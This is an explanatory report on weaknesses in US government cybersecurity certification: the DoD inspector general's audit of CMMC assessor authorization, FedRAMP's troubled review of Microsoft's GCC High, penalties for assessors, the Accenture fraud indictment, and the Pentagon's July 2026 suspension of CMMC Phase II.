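| Create a quality check for the whole authorization process | ISO/IEC 17011 already covers quality | Unresolved | Open |
| Confirm that every C3PAO has signed the agreement and code | The Cyber AB says they all have | Resolved | Open |
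| Put the certification requirement for quality control leads in writing | The new rule requires a certified assessor to do quality reviews | Closed | Closed |
| Check the certification of every firm's quality control lead | Reauthorization will cover this | Resolved | Open |
| Check employment records at candidate firms | The rule and an open market limit what the Pentagon can demand | Unresolved | Open |
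| Check employment records at firms already authorized | Same reply | Unresolved | Open |
| Write a formal reauthorization process that covers every requirement | It will be the same as the first authorization | Resolved | Open |
| Make C3PAOs report relevant changes immediately | A contract change will require timely reports | Resolved | Open |
| Clarify in the assessment guides that the inactive-accounts requirement covers group accounts | NIST's text already covers groups | Unresolved | Open |
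| Retest inactive accounts at every authorized C3PAO | DIBCAC will review 25 percent of recent assessments | Unresolved | No longer on the open list |

The inspector general had asked for the Cyber AB to verify a C3PAO's claim that someone was on its staff. In its reply about employment records, the CIO's office said that it couldn't force C3PAOs to hire assessors as permanent staff, which the inspector general hadn't requested.

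Both sides agreed that the text already covers group accounts. The inspector general still wanted clearer guides because DIBCAC's own assessors had made mistakes using the existing ones. The Defense Contract Management Agency preferred to focus on the assessors, and promised to email everyone at DIBCAC, hold a training session and review its course. DIBCAC was also planning a new position for someone outside the assessment team who would observe or review a sample of assessments. Each team already had its own quality assurance official, so an outsider seems worth trying.

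The 2026 statuses come from a tracking page by DoD OIG, the inspector general's office. A recommendation may be open only because the Pentagon hasn't sent proof that it acted. For example, the Pentagon had promised that the Cyber AB's reauthorization process would check quality reviewers. The Cyber AB was already putting firms through that process less than a week after the date of the audit report, when the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert (2025) announced its reauthorization. More than a year later, the recommendation about those reviewers was still open.

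Of all the recommendations, the retest would have the most useful result to know. It is no longer listed as open, so DIBCAC has presumably satisfied the inspector general. If DIBCAC reviewed a quarter or all of its recent assessments of C3PAOs, it should know how many other firms passed without a proper rule for inactive accounts, but it doesn't appear to have published that number.

### Were these only paperwork faults?

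Parts of the industry weren't alarmed. The compliance company Summit 7 discussed the whole audit in a four-part podcast. The description of the last episode, *C3PAO Authorization Audit Pt. 4 of 4*, says that none of the findings so far came close to "spelling doom" for CMMC. Summit 7 sells help with CMMC and would lose business if the program collapsed.

The faults at the Cyber AB look mostly like poor record-keeping. The firms may well have signed their agreements and employed the people they listed, and the Pentagon could fix the gaps by collecting documents. The new rule has already dealt with the certification of quality reviewers.

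The DIBCAC cases are harder to dismiss as paperwork. Of the 12 requirements, only DIBCAC's assessment examines a firm's security, and by the Pentagon's own account DIBCAC's assessors got the result wrong for at least one of the three firms. They missed a gap in a written policy, but C3PAOs spend much of their time checking written policies.

Others took the audit much more seriously. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), which the law firm Wiley Rein also published, calls the weaknesses "critical" and warns that contractors who rely on improperly authorized C3PAOs could face liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That risk seems exaggerated for a contractor that chose a C3PAO from the official marketplace, since it can't see the Cyber AB's files. The article also says that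 two C3PAOs received authorization without signing the agreement, but the auditors found only that the signed copies were missing.

In a press release, DoD Inspector General Robert Storch warned of "a ripple effect of risks" in which unqualified assessors could lead the Pentagon to award contracts to companies with weak security. This is plausible, but the auditors had no evidence on how often it happened. They finished their work before the final CMMC rule took effect, so no C3PAO had yet issued a certificate under it.

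### Evidence since the audit

In its August letter, The Cyber AB reported that there were more than 110 C3PAOs and that C3PAOs had certified about 2,000 contractors at Level 2 since early 2025. The Pentagon suspended the general requirement for these certificates in July 2026, but C3PAOs can still issue them and DIBCAC still assesses C3PAOs, according to The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements*.

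GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the main federal audit since then, found that the Pentagon's plans for CMMC fully addressed six of seven elements of a good strategy. The Pentagon had not systematically assessed risks outside its control, such as a shortage of private assessors. Officials said they could waive assessments if problems arose, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. GAO reviewed planning documents and interviewed officials and industry representatives, but it didn't check whether any C3PAO had assessed a contractor correctly.

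GAO's figures give one reason to worry about consistency. The program had 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and the Cyber AB counted more than 1,100 the following August. If the two counts are comparable, at least 40 percent of the assessors had been certified for less than nine months. New assessors may know the rules well from their recent exams, but they have had less practice with cases where the rules are unclear.

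Data on overturned results could show how well C3PAOs assess contractors. Results can change on appeal under the Cyber AB's *Appeals Process* or when DIBCAC reassesses a contractor. Neither the Cyber AB nor DIBCAC appears to have published how many results it has changed. The Cyber AB says in its letter that the certificates "instill trust and confidence" in contractors' security, but it does not say how many certificates it or DIBCAC has checked.

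Even with complete figures, appeals would mostly reveal assessors who were too strict. DIBCAC's reassessments could reveal lenient ones, but they are prompted by specific doubts about a company, so a high reversal rate among them wouldn't apply to other certificates. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat would avoid that problem.

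## What happened when assessors could not see inside Microsoft's GCC High?

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for agencies and defense contractors with sensitive information. FedRAMP spent more than four years reviewing it and never got the security diagrams it had asked for, but authorized GCC High anyway in December 2024. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the assessors Coalfire and Kratos both recommended the product, although they had privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed.

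ProPublica reconstructed the case in March 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The documents cover FedRAMP's dispute with Microsoft well, but there is much less evidence of what the assessors said in private.

### The Justice Department's approval

ProPublica gives no reason why Kratos replaced Coalfire as the product's assessor.

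The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. Some of its officials were nervous about putting court and law enforcement records in the cloud, and department rules allowed only U.S. citizens to help maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. Its technology specialists thought GCC High could meet these needs. After a 3PAO assessed the product, the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, its deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department.

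FedRAMP received the package that April. GCC High was already listed on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process", and agencies could use it during the review, so a longer review gave more of them time to adopt it.

### The missing diagrams

An email usually passes through several servers on its way to the recipient. Some may decrypt it, for instance to check for viruses, and encrypt it again before sending it on. A data flow diagram shows each step, so a reviewer can see whether the message ever travels unprotected.

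FedRAMP asked for such diagrams for every service in GCC High. When Microsoft said this was too challenging, FedRAMP suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper about its encryption strategy, but it left out where the data is encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing how much detail it wanted. According to a former reviewer, the two sides never got past Exchange.

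John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the drawings, and Microsoft said it had found other ways to share the information. The template weakens Bergin's argument, although it was for one company and wasn't a published standard for all. Members of the FedRAMP team also said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

Microsoft may not have had good diagrams to give. Two people who helped build cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which relied partly on decades-old code. Without a reliable map of the system, an assessor would have had difficulty deciding what to test.

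The missing diagrams don't prove that any data traveled unencrypted, and ProPublica doesn't report that reviewers found any that did. An assessor can test encryption without a diagram by checking the connections it knows about, but it would miss any others.

### The back channel

FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share concerns in confidence. ProPublica explained in a follow-up article in April that assessors might otherwise keep quiet for fear of angering clients and losing business.

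The former reviewer says that Coalfire and Kratos both used this channel in 2020, and that they "readily admitted" it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment.

People who worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that the channel revealed security problems the government might never have heard about, but conceded that it undermined the purpose of having independent assessors. If an assessor can tell FedRAMP one thing and write another, someone who reads only the official report can't know whether the assessor believes it. Other agencies considering GCC High had this problem unless FedRAMP or the assessors warned them separately.

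The channel may also have made some official reports worse, because an assessor who has warned FedRAMP privately might feel less obliged to put the same warning in writing. There is no direct evidence of this, and nobody appears to have published how often assessors used the channel, so it's unclear from this case how many other reports left something out.

GSA says assessors should report such problems as formal findings, which every agency that read the package would also have seen. The assessor could have simply written that it couldn't verify where Microsoft encrypted its data. But it would have had to tell Microsoft, its own client, that Microsoft's documents weren't good enough.

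Another FedRAMP rule may have discouraged such frankness. FedRAMP's *300-0*, its introductory course for assessors, warns that a firm can face corrective action for making a conditional recommendation. An assessor with incomplete evidence therefore can't recommend a product on the condition that the missing documents arrive later. It has to recommend the product outright or decline to, and it could lose the client by declining. The course dates from after the 2022 FedRAMP law, so the rule may have been different when Coalfire and Kratos first raised their concerns.

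### How the companies replied

Kratos stands by its official assessment and its recommendation of GCC High. It "absolutely refutes" the claim that it "ever would sign off on a product we were unable to fully vet." It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams that FedRAMP required. Kratos also says it spent a lot of time working with FedRAMP on the review and doesn't regard those discussions as backchanneling. So it agrees that it talked to FedRAMP, but not that it admitted its assessment was inadequate.

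Coalfire asked ProPublica for written questions and then declined to respond.

Microsoft said it had always been responsive to Kratos and FedRAMP and had provided "comprehensive documentation". It also said it was unaware of any backchanneling and didn't believe it had been needed. Microsoft's lack of awareness is weak evidence against the reviewer's account, because assessors would have used a confidential channel to keep Microsoft from finding out.

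FedRAMP thought Kratos should have been "pushing back" on Microsoft more, according to the former reviewer. It placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to a loss of recognition. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors additional training. Its reply confirms that FedRAMP was unhappy with its work, but not that Kratos had admitted anything in private.

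The main claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP still lacked the diagrams in October 2023 | Email from FedRAMP's interim director |
| Microsoft's representative said FedRAMP should accept the earlier reviews | Meeting minutes, which the representative doesn't dispute |
| The 2024 review team lacked confidence in its ability to assess GCC High's security | Internal summary that ProPublica reviewed |
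| Kratos recommended GCC High | Kratos's own statement |
| Coalfire recommended GCC High | A former reviewer; Coalfire didn't respond |
| Both firms privately said they couldn't get enough information | A former reviewer; Kratos denies having approved a product it couldn't fully vet |
| FedRAMP's authorization came with a warning about unknown risks | People familiar with the cover report |

The reviewer's account of the private conversations is plausible, since FedRAMP's own staff had the same trouble getting information. But FedRAMP and Kratos had been in a dispute, and the reviewer, a former FedRAMP employee or contractor, may remember the conversations in a way that favors FedRAMP. Notes from the 2020 conversations could settle the question, but none have become public.

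### FedRAMP ends the review

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized, and stole emails from senior officials. The White House's chief information security officer called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. After the call, Conrad believed that the White House would support FedRAMP if it stood firm, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers broke into a service it had authorized.

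That October, Conrad told Microsoft by email that FedRAMP was ending the review. Staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions but still didn't have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted an authorization.

The 480 hours average only about 11 hours a month over the three and a half years since April 2020. That is very little for a large product at FedRAMP's highest security level, and it suggests that FedRAMP needed to rely heavily on the assessors.

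A FedRAMP reviewer told Justice Department officials that FedRAMP was asking no more of Microsoft than of other providers. According to the minutes, the reviewer added that the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside a hidden part of the system.

### Should a regulator accept its auditors' answers?

In December 2023 the two sides met at GSA's headquarters. Bergin interrupted a FedRAMP presentation to say that the assessor and the Justice Department had already reviewed GCC High, and that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" their findings. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, supported Bergin. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the GCC High decisions.

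Bergin later told ProPublica that evaluating cloud products is the assessors' job and that FedRAMP approves the assessors. If FedRAMP didn't trust Kratos's work, Bergin said, that was "not a 'me' problem" and FedRAMP should have taken it up with Kratos.

Bergin has a point about fairness. Microsoft had hired a firm from FedRAMP's list, so it could reasonably expect FedRAMP to give the assessment some weight. A provider can't easily tell that FedRAMP has lost confidence in a listed firm unless FedRAMP says so.

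But FedRAMP never promised to accept everything a recognized firm submits. In its course for assessors, FedRAMP tells them to take its feedback and collect more evidence when necessary, and warns that poor work may invalidate a provider's package. Accepting every recognized firm's findings would also have meant accepting the poor testing that FedRAMP was still complaining about in fiscal year 2024.

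Giving the assessor the final say would also have let Microsoft influence the result by choosing whom to hire.

It's also unclear which of Kratos's answers FedRAMP was supposed to accept. If the former reviewer is right, Kratos officially recommended GCC High but said privately that it couldn't get enough information to assess the product properly. A regulator that took the private answer seriously would have done more checking, as FedRAMP did.

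In a July 2024 memo, the White House rejected Bergin's view of FedRAMP's role and called on the program to do "rigorous reviews" and to "consistently assess and validate" providers' complex architectures and encryption schemes. The memo came after the meeting, so it couldn't have settled the argument at the time.

### How the assessment helped Microsoft sell GCC High

Microsoft could sell GCC High to defense contractors without FedRAMP authorization if the product met the Pentagon's equivalent requirements. Wakeman (2024), a Microsoft security architect, writes in the post *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* that equivalency takes the same work as a FedRAMP authorization, "minus the FedRAMP PMO's review" (the PMO is FedRAMP's program office). Kratos's assessment could therefore count for contractors even though the government's review had stalled.

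Wakeman told customers in a post that Kratos had "successfully assessed" GCC High and that Microsoft was working with FedRAMP on "any outstanding administrative concerns." The post first appeared in April 2024, six months after Conrad ended the review, and Wakeman last updated it that July. It gave contractors little reason to suspect that FedRAMP's staff thought they couldn't see how the product protected its data.

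Boeing and other companies bought GCC High. Wakeman adds that many C3PAOs had used GCC High and Azure Government, another Microsoft cloud, when they passed their own assessments by DIBCAC. If Kratos's assessment was inadequate, some of the firms that assess defense contractors may have relied on it for their own security.

### Authorization in December 2024

In the summer of 2024, FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence, but its leader soon complained of "getting stiff-armed" by the company.

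The reviewers got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. Wakeman lists 18 services on the Office 365 side of the product. In those two, the reviewers found problems they considered "fundamental", including problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. They reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

Assessors are supposed to validate vulnerability scans themselves, so these findings also raise questions about Kratos's work. Kratos may have reported the same problems and recommended the product anyway, or it may have missed them. The two teams may also have looked at different evidence. Kratos's report isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

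The team still favored authorization. It wrote in its summary that refusing would affect several agencies already using GCC High, and that authorizing the product with conditions for continued oversight would be a "better value." FedRAMP did so on December 26. Microsoft's Salmon (2024) confirms the date in a later update to *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* People familiar with the cover report say it listed the deficiencies and noted that the product carried unknown risks.

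Microsoft says it never received the team's negative feedback. After hearing the findings from ProPublica, Bergin called them "pretty damning" and said that such words from an assessor would be worrying.

### The assessors' part and FedRAMP's part

If the former reviewer's account is accurate, Coalfire and Kratos failed at the most important part of their job by recommending a product they couldn't properly assess and keeping the reason out of the official record. If Kratos's account is accurate, it did a full assessment that FedRAMP was wrong to criticize, and it learned enough to assess a system that FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't understand in 480 hours. This is possible, since an assessor may spend more time with a provider's engineers, but Kratos hasn't publicly explained how it did so.

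FedRAMP's decision was a separate failure. By December 2024 it had its own negative findings and no longer needed the assessors to alert it to problems. It could have rejected the package years earlier, when fewer agencies would have had to switch.

There is a reasonable case for FedRAMP's decision to authorize GCC High. Agencies were already using it under their own authorizations, so a refusal might not have removed it from any of them. Authorizing it at least let FedRAMP attach conditions and a warning. But it also gave Microsoft the government's seal of approval, and buyers who saw only the Marketplace listing wouldn't have seen the warning. Other providers could learn that a product is hard to reject once enough agencies depend on it.

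FedRAMP authorized GCC High mainly because it was already widely used, and the assessors' work had helped it spread. The Justice Department approved the product after a 3PAO assessed it, and Microsoft cited Kratos's work when marketing it to contractors.

GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. GCC High seems to fail even this narrower test, because the 2024 team concluded that the problems it found, including the lack of proper documentation, impaired "the ability to make informed risk decisions."

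### The engineers missing from the security plan

In 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service its cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that the written security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

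Assessors are supposed to compare the security plan with what the provider actually does, so this omission is relevant to them too. In an investigation of Microsoft's cloud work for the Defense Department, ProPublica asked Kratos about a similar gap. Kratos replied that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately" but didn't say whether Microsoft had documented them accurately in that case.

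Microsoft said it had shown Kratos, but not federal officials directly, how it escorted workers who hadn't passed screening. Kratos didn't say whether its assessors knew that these workers could be foreign. If they did, they had important information that the government lacked. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP accreditations compared the company's role in the process to "leading the witness".

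### Responses since March 2026

Microsoft replied to ProPublica's investigation the day it was published. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) criticized "recent flawed reporting" and described the review of GCC High as "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer wrote that repeated exchanges with assessors and FedRAMP are normal for a large cloud service, and that authorizing a service with a plan for fixing the remaining problems is standard practice.

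Both statements are fair general descriptions of FedRAMP, but Lorimer doesn't mention the diagrams, the back channel or what the assessors allegedly said. Calling the review exhaustive is also hard to justify when its last team examined only two services. Lorimer may be including the work of the assessors and the Justice Department, but then the description depends on the disputed assessments.

Microsoft says it has met the conditions of its authorization. FedRAMP is poorly placed to check this, partly because it has so few staff. It also now tells agencies that it has limited contact with providers after certification and that agencies will probably be the first to notice a failure. But GAO found in its June audit that agencies don't always review providers' monitoring reports.

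No government office appears to have published an investigation of what Coalfire and Kratos did. FedRAMP has changed what it expects of assessors, though it hasn't presented the changes as a response to this case. In its guidance for the 2026 rules, FedRAMP tells assessors to "report disagreements plainly". Its page about the changes for assessors adds that they will be expected to take part in FedRAMP's own review and explain their concerns. This gives assessors an official way to raise the kind of problem that Coalfire and Kratos reportedly raised in private. But they will take part alongside the provider, so an assessor afraid of losing the client may still say nothing.

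## What penalties follow a dishonest or careless assessment?

An assessor that does poor work can lose the government approval it needs to conduct assessments. The company it assessed can face heavier penalties, including lost contracts, payments of millions of dollars under the False Claims Act, and criminal charges against employees who lie to assessors. No 3PAO or C3PAO appears to have faced a lawsuit or criminal charge over an assessment.

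### FedRAMP's sanctions

FedRAMP sets seven performance standards for assessors. Four concern the documents they submit, and the other three cover accurate testing, independence from the provider and the handling of evidence.

FedRAMP's staff can check whether documents meet its standards by reading them, but they don't routinely repeat any tests. Sanctions therefore probably result more often from sloppy paperwork than from wrong findings.

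| Step | What can lead to it |
|---|---|
| Consultation meeting | Unqualified staff, or assessing a service too soon after advising on it |
| Corrective action plan | The same violations, poor performance, risks in how the firm is run, or too few assessments |
| "In Remediation" label on the Marketplace | A problem found by A2LA that the firm hasn't fixed after 75 days |
| Loss of recognition | Serious violations, lapsed accreditation, or a rejected plan for doing more assessments |
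| Permanent exclusion | A second revocation |

FedRAMP can revoke a firm's recognition immediately for some violations, without going through the earlier steps. The rules don't specify how poor a firm's work must be before FedRAMP demands a plan, or how long the firm then has to improve. A firm that loses recognition must meet A2LA's conditions before it can return, and may first have to show acceptable work in A2LA's general cybersecurity program.

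The recognition rules impose no fines. They also don't require anyone to redo a revoked firm's earlier assessments, so a service could keep a certification based on work that FedRAMP no longer trusts. A corrective action plan alone may not deter much, as in the invented example of a lenient 3PAO.

FedRAMP doesn't appear to publish how often it has used any of these sanctions. ProPublica's reporting revealed the only corrective action plan that has become public, which was Kratos's. FedRAMP is more open about cloud providers. In July 2026 it emailed their security contacts to check whether they would answer, and sent several reminders to those who didn't. FedRAMP (2026) then published the results and a list of services that would face revocation unless their providers submitted a corrective action plan by August 4. A similar list for assessors would help agencies decide which reports to read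 more carefully.

### CMMC's sanctions

The CMMC rule in the eCFR requires C3PAOs to follow the Cyber AB's policies on conflicts of interest, professional conduct and ethics. The Cyber AB (2024) announced version 2.0 of its code of conduct on the day the rule took effect. A firm that breaks the code can lose its authorization.

This threat used to depend on the firm having signed the code, and the Cyber AB had no signed copy for two of the firms that the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) audited. The final rule may have reduced the problem, because it requires every C3PAO to follow the code whether or not there is a signed copy on file.

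The firm's internal quality review comes before any penalty and lets the team correct a mistake before the firm issues a certificate.

Assessors can appeal some sanctions. The Cyber AB accepts appeals concerning certified individuals found to have violated the code. It won't accept a C3PAO's appeal against an authorization decision if the C3PAO is really objecting to DIBCAC's assessment of the firm. Those objections have to go through DIBCAC's own process.

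The rule in the eCFR allows a DIBCAC reassessment to override a contractor's certificate. If that happens, the contractor loses the status it needs to compete for some contracts. Any action against the C3PAO that issued the certificate would be taken separately, under the code of conduct.

The Cyber AB doesn't appear to have published how many C3PAOs it has suspended or removed, or how many assessors have been disciplined. A count of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing how many certificates were re-checked.

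### The Accenture indictment

The most detailed public account of a company allegedly deceiving its assessors comes from a criminal case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer on December 9, 2025. Prosecutors allege that from about March 2020 to November 2021, she misled federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform that the Army and other agencies used.

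The indictment doesn't name Hillmer's employer. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) matched the indictment's dates to what appears to be her LinkedIn profile, which lists a job at Accenture's federal consulting arm. Accenture says it reported the matter to the government after an internal review, and it faces no charges.

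Hillmer oversaw the platform's assessments and authorizations. The company wanted to raise the platform to FedRAMP High. It also had an Army contract for a payroll and pension system that required a separate Pentagon authorization. Six agencies used the platform or planned to, under contracts worth about $250 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, an order from June 2026, summarizes the allegations and the documents behind them. Together with press accounts of the indictment, it gives this sequence:

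| Date | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The company submits a change request that misrepresents more than 100 controls |
| June 2020 | An outside firm warns that more than 100 controls and readiness requirements aren't in place |
| July 2020 | The company submits a report on its readiness for FedRAMP High anyway |
| December 2020 and May 2021 | Security plans and assessment reports with false statements go to the government |
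| August and September 2021 | Assessors and Army officials receive presentations with outdated diagrams of the platform |

Prosecutors identified the outside firm as Kratos. Its warning helps balance the GCC High dispute, since here Kratos seems to have given a client very unwelcome news. It's unclear whether Kratos also did any of the later assessments.

The security plans described multi-factor authentication, automated account management, continuous monitoring and incident response as "fully implemented". Prosecutors say this was false, and that Hillmer told others to hide the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform's FedRAMP compliance* quotes a July 2021 chat in which an employee told her that "we've dodged the [multi-factor authentication] implementation bullet for now". According to the indictment,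 she replied with a fingers-crossed emoji.

The government also alleges that security assessment reports contained false statements. A 3PAO writes these reports, so if the government is right, an assessor repeated the company's false claims under its own name. The assessor may have been careful but misled by a convincing demonstration, or may have carelessly copied from the security plan. The public record doesn't show which tests the assessor ran.

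Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud (up to 20 years in prison), one of major government fraud (up to 10 years), and two of obstructing a federal audit (up to five years each). The obstruction counts matter most for other companies because, if they hold up, lying to one's own assessor could be the same crime as lying to a government auditor. In summarizing the case, the court describes a 3PAO as "a federal auditor", although the client hires and pays it.

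Hillmer has pleaded not guilty, according to ProPublica. Her lawyers asked the court to make prosecutors list every false statement, arguing that even the five groups of controls prosecutors had identified contained about 67 controls. Judge Loren AliKhan refused on June 17, 2026, because the indictment, a disclosure letter and the evidence already handed over gave Hillmer enough information to prepare a defense. The decision did not address whether the charges are true. No trial date or verdict appears to be public.

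### The False Claims Act

Most cybersecurity cases against contractors are civil. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government on false grounds can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a contract requires certain security measures and the company falsely says it has them, its invoices under that contract can be false claims, even if the product works.

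A company can be liable for "knowingly" making a false statement if it lies deliberately, avoids finding out whether the statement is true, or recklessly disregards the truth, but not if it makes an honest mistake. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which gives those who know about hidden faults a reason to report them.

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million in a March 2025 settlement. In January 2021, it had reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the requirements that CMMC Level 2 also uses. A consultant it hired told the company in July 2022 that the real score was -142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In May 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million over a system that allegedly lacked required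 protections.

In both the MORSECORP and Accenture cases, an outside firm reportedly told the company about serious gaps before the government found out. A company that hires someone to find its weaknesses privately has less reason to hide them than one that needs a passing result, but the private report stays with the company.

In 2025 the Justice Department settled with eight organizations over cybersecurity and recovered almost $40 million, an average of about $5 million each, according to Wilson Sonsini. That is enough to hurt a small contractor but not a very large one. Contractors can be liable whether or not a C3PAO is involved. Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues (2026) advise in *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* that contractors remain exposed while the general requirement for third-party certification is on hold.

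### Could an assessor be liable too?

The False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to make a false claim, so in principle the government could sue a C3PAO that knowingly issued an undeserved certificate. Ordinary carelessness wouldn't be enough, and it would be hard to prove that the C3PAO knew if the file contained plausible evidence for each requirement.

No such case against a 3PAO or C3PAO seems to be publicly known. ProPublica found no public sign of one against anyone involved in authorizing GCC High. Undisclosed cases could exist, because courts keep whistleblower suits under the Act secret while the government investigates.

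Other lawsuits are also unlikely. An agency that relied on a bad report usually has no contract with the assessor, because the provider hired the assessor. The provider has a contract but little reason to complain about a report that was too favorable. A company might sue if its assessor missed a vulnerability that hackers later exploited, but it would have to explain what it had told the assessor.

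The General Services Administration told ProPublica that it sends investigators credible evidence of materially false statements by cloud providers. But someone has to find that evidence first, and the assessment report will contain little of it if the deception succeeded.

### How an assessor can avoid being deceived

An honest assessor who follows every procedure can still write a false report if they see only what the client chooses to show. For example, the client can demonstrate multi-factor authentication with an account for which it works.

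Even a very small test can expose a large lie if the assessor chooses the sample. Suppose a company has set up hardware keys for 100 of its 400 accounts. If the company chooses five accounts to demonstrate, it can pick five that have keys. If the assessor chooses five at random, the chance that all five have keys is about 0.1 percent.

The allegations in the Accenture case suggest several checks that would be harder to stage:

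| What the company allegedly misrepresented | A check that depends less on the client |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication with hardware keys | Choose accounts at random from the live directory and try to log in without the key |
| Automated account management | Compare the payroll department's list of recent leavers with the accounts that still work |
| Central collection of logs | Do something harmless on a randomly chosen server and look for it in the central log |
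| Real-time alerts and incident response | Set off a harmless alarm without warning the security staff and see how they respond |
| Current architecture | Scan the network and compare the results with the diagrams and the hosting company's bills |

One senior person at the client would have to approve some of these tests so that they don't disrupt the service. If that person is hiding the faults, they could warn others. The assessor can limit this risk by agreeing on a period of several weeks and choosing the exact day on its own.

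Interviews can help if the assessor chooses whom to speak to and the manager responsible for passing the assessment isn't in the room. At least one employee allegedly warned Hillmer repeatedly that the platform didn't comply. An assessor who had interviewed that employee privately might have heard the same warning, though employees may be afraid to contradict their boss.

Assessors should also ask the client in writing for every recent outside review and its own list of unfinished controls. In the Accenture case, prosecutors say that both Kratos's findings and the company's internal spreadsheets recorded which controls were missing. A dishonest client could withhold such records, but only by giving a specific answer that would be easier to prove false later than a vague claim about good security.

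Even with these checks, the client controls the assessor's access and could prepare one part of the system for inspection while hiding the rest. Bills and network scans make this harder, but an assessor may still miss equipment that appears in neither. The checks also take extra time, which would cut into the profit of an assessor on a fixed fee.

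## Why did the Pentagon suspend its third-party certification requirement?

The Pentagon suspended the requirement on July 13, 2026, arguing that certification cost small companies too much and that there were too few assessors to meet a November deadline. The shortage was probably real, although some of the figures officials quoted exaggerated it. The cost argument is weaker because most of the expense comes from security measures that contractors must have even without an outside assessment.

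### Assessors and the contractors who needed them

The number of authorized C3PAOs rose from 48 in September 2023, according to the DoD inspector general, to 92 in December 2025, according to GAO. At that point, another 14 firms had passed DIBCAC's assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a letter to the Pentagon about the suspension, reports more than 110 C3PAOs by August 2026.

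The number of certified assessors rose faster, from 633 in December to more than 1,100 in August. But only 290 of the 633 could lead a team, a role that requires at least five years of cybersecurity experience, five of management and three of assessment or audit work. Every team needs a lead, so newly certified assessors add less capacity than the totals suggest.

The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies. In its final rule, it estimated that about 76,000 of them would need a C3PAO, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026). SBA (2026) described a much wider gap, with more than 120,000 small businesses and "only about 100 approved assessors." The 120,000 seems to include companies that could have assessed themselves, and the 100 were firms, not individual assessors. By August there were about ten certified assessors for every firm. Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC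 Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) contains the same confusion between firms and assessors, with experts calling for thousands of assessors instead of around 100.

A rough calculation suggests that thousands of individual assessors are needed. Certificates last three years, so 76,000 contractors would need about 25,300 assessments a year. Each assessment takes three certified assessors, two on the team and one to review the work. The table shows how many assessments 1,100 assessors could complete if they worked full time in groups of three for 50 weeks a year. The time per assessment is an assumption.

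| Time per assessment | Assessments a year | Assessors needed for 76,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 18,300 | 1,500 |
| Two weeks | 9,200 | 3,000 |
| Three weeks | 6,100 | 4,600 |

The reviewer needs less time than the team, so true capacity could be somewhat higher, but many assessors also do consulting or other work, which would lower it. Unless assessments are very quick, the program had too few people to certify everyone.

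Not every contractor would have needed a certificate by November 2026, though, because the requirement would have applied only to some new contracts at first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), another law firm's article, CMMC would have reached all defense contracts in November 2028. The Cyber AB says there would have been enough assessors by the end of 2028, but it has an interest in saying so, and its letter doesn't include a forecast of demand. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many contractors would have needed a certificate in the first few months either, so it's hard to say how severe the shortage would have been in November 2026.

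C3PAOs certified about 2,000 contractors between early 2025 and August 2026, or roughly one per firm per month. At that pace, certifying the remaining 74,000 would take almost 60 years. But most contractors didn't yet need a certificate, so the pace reflects early demand more than the assessors' capacity.

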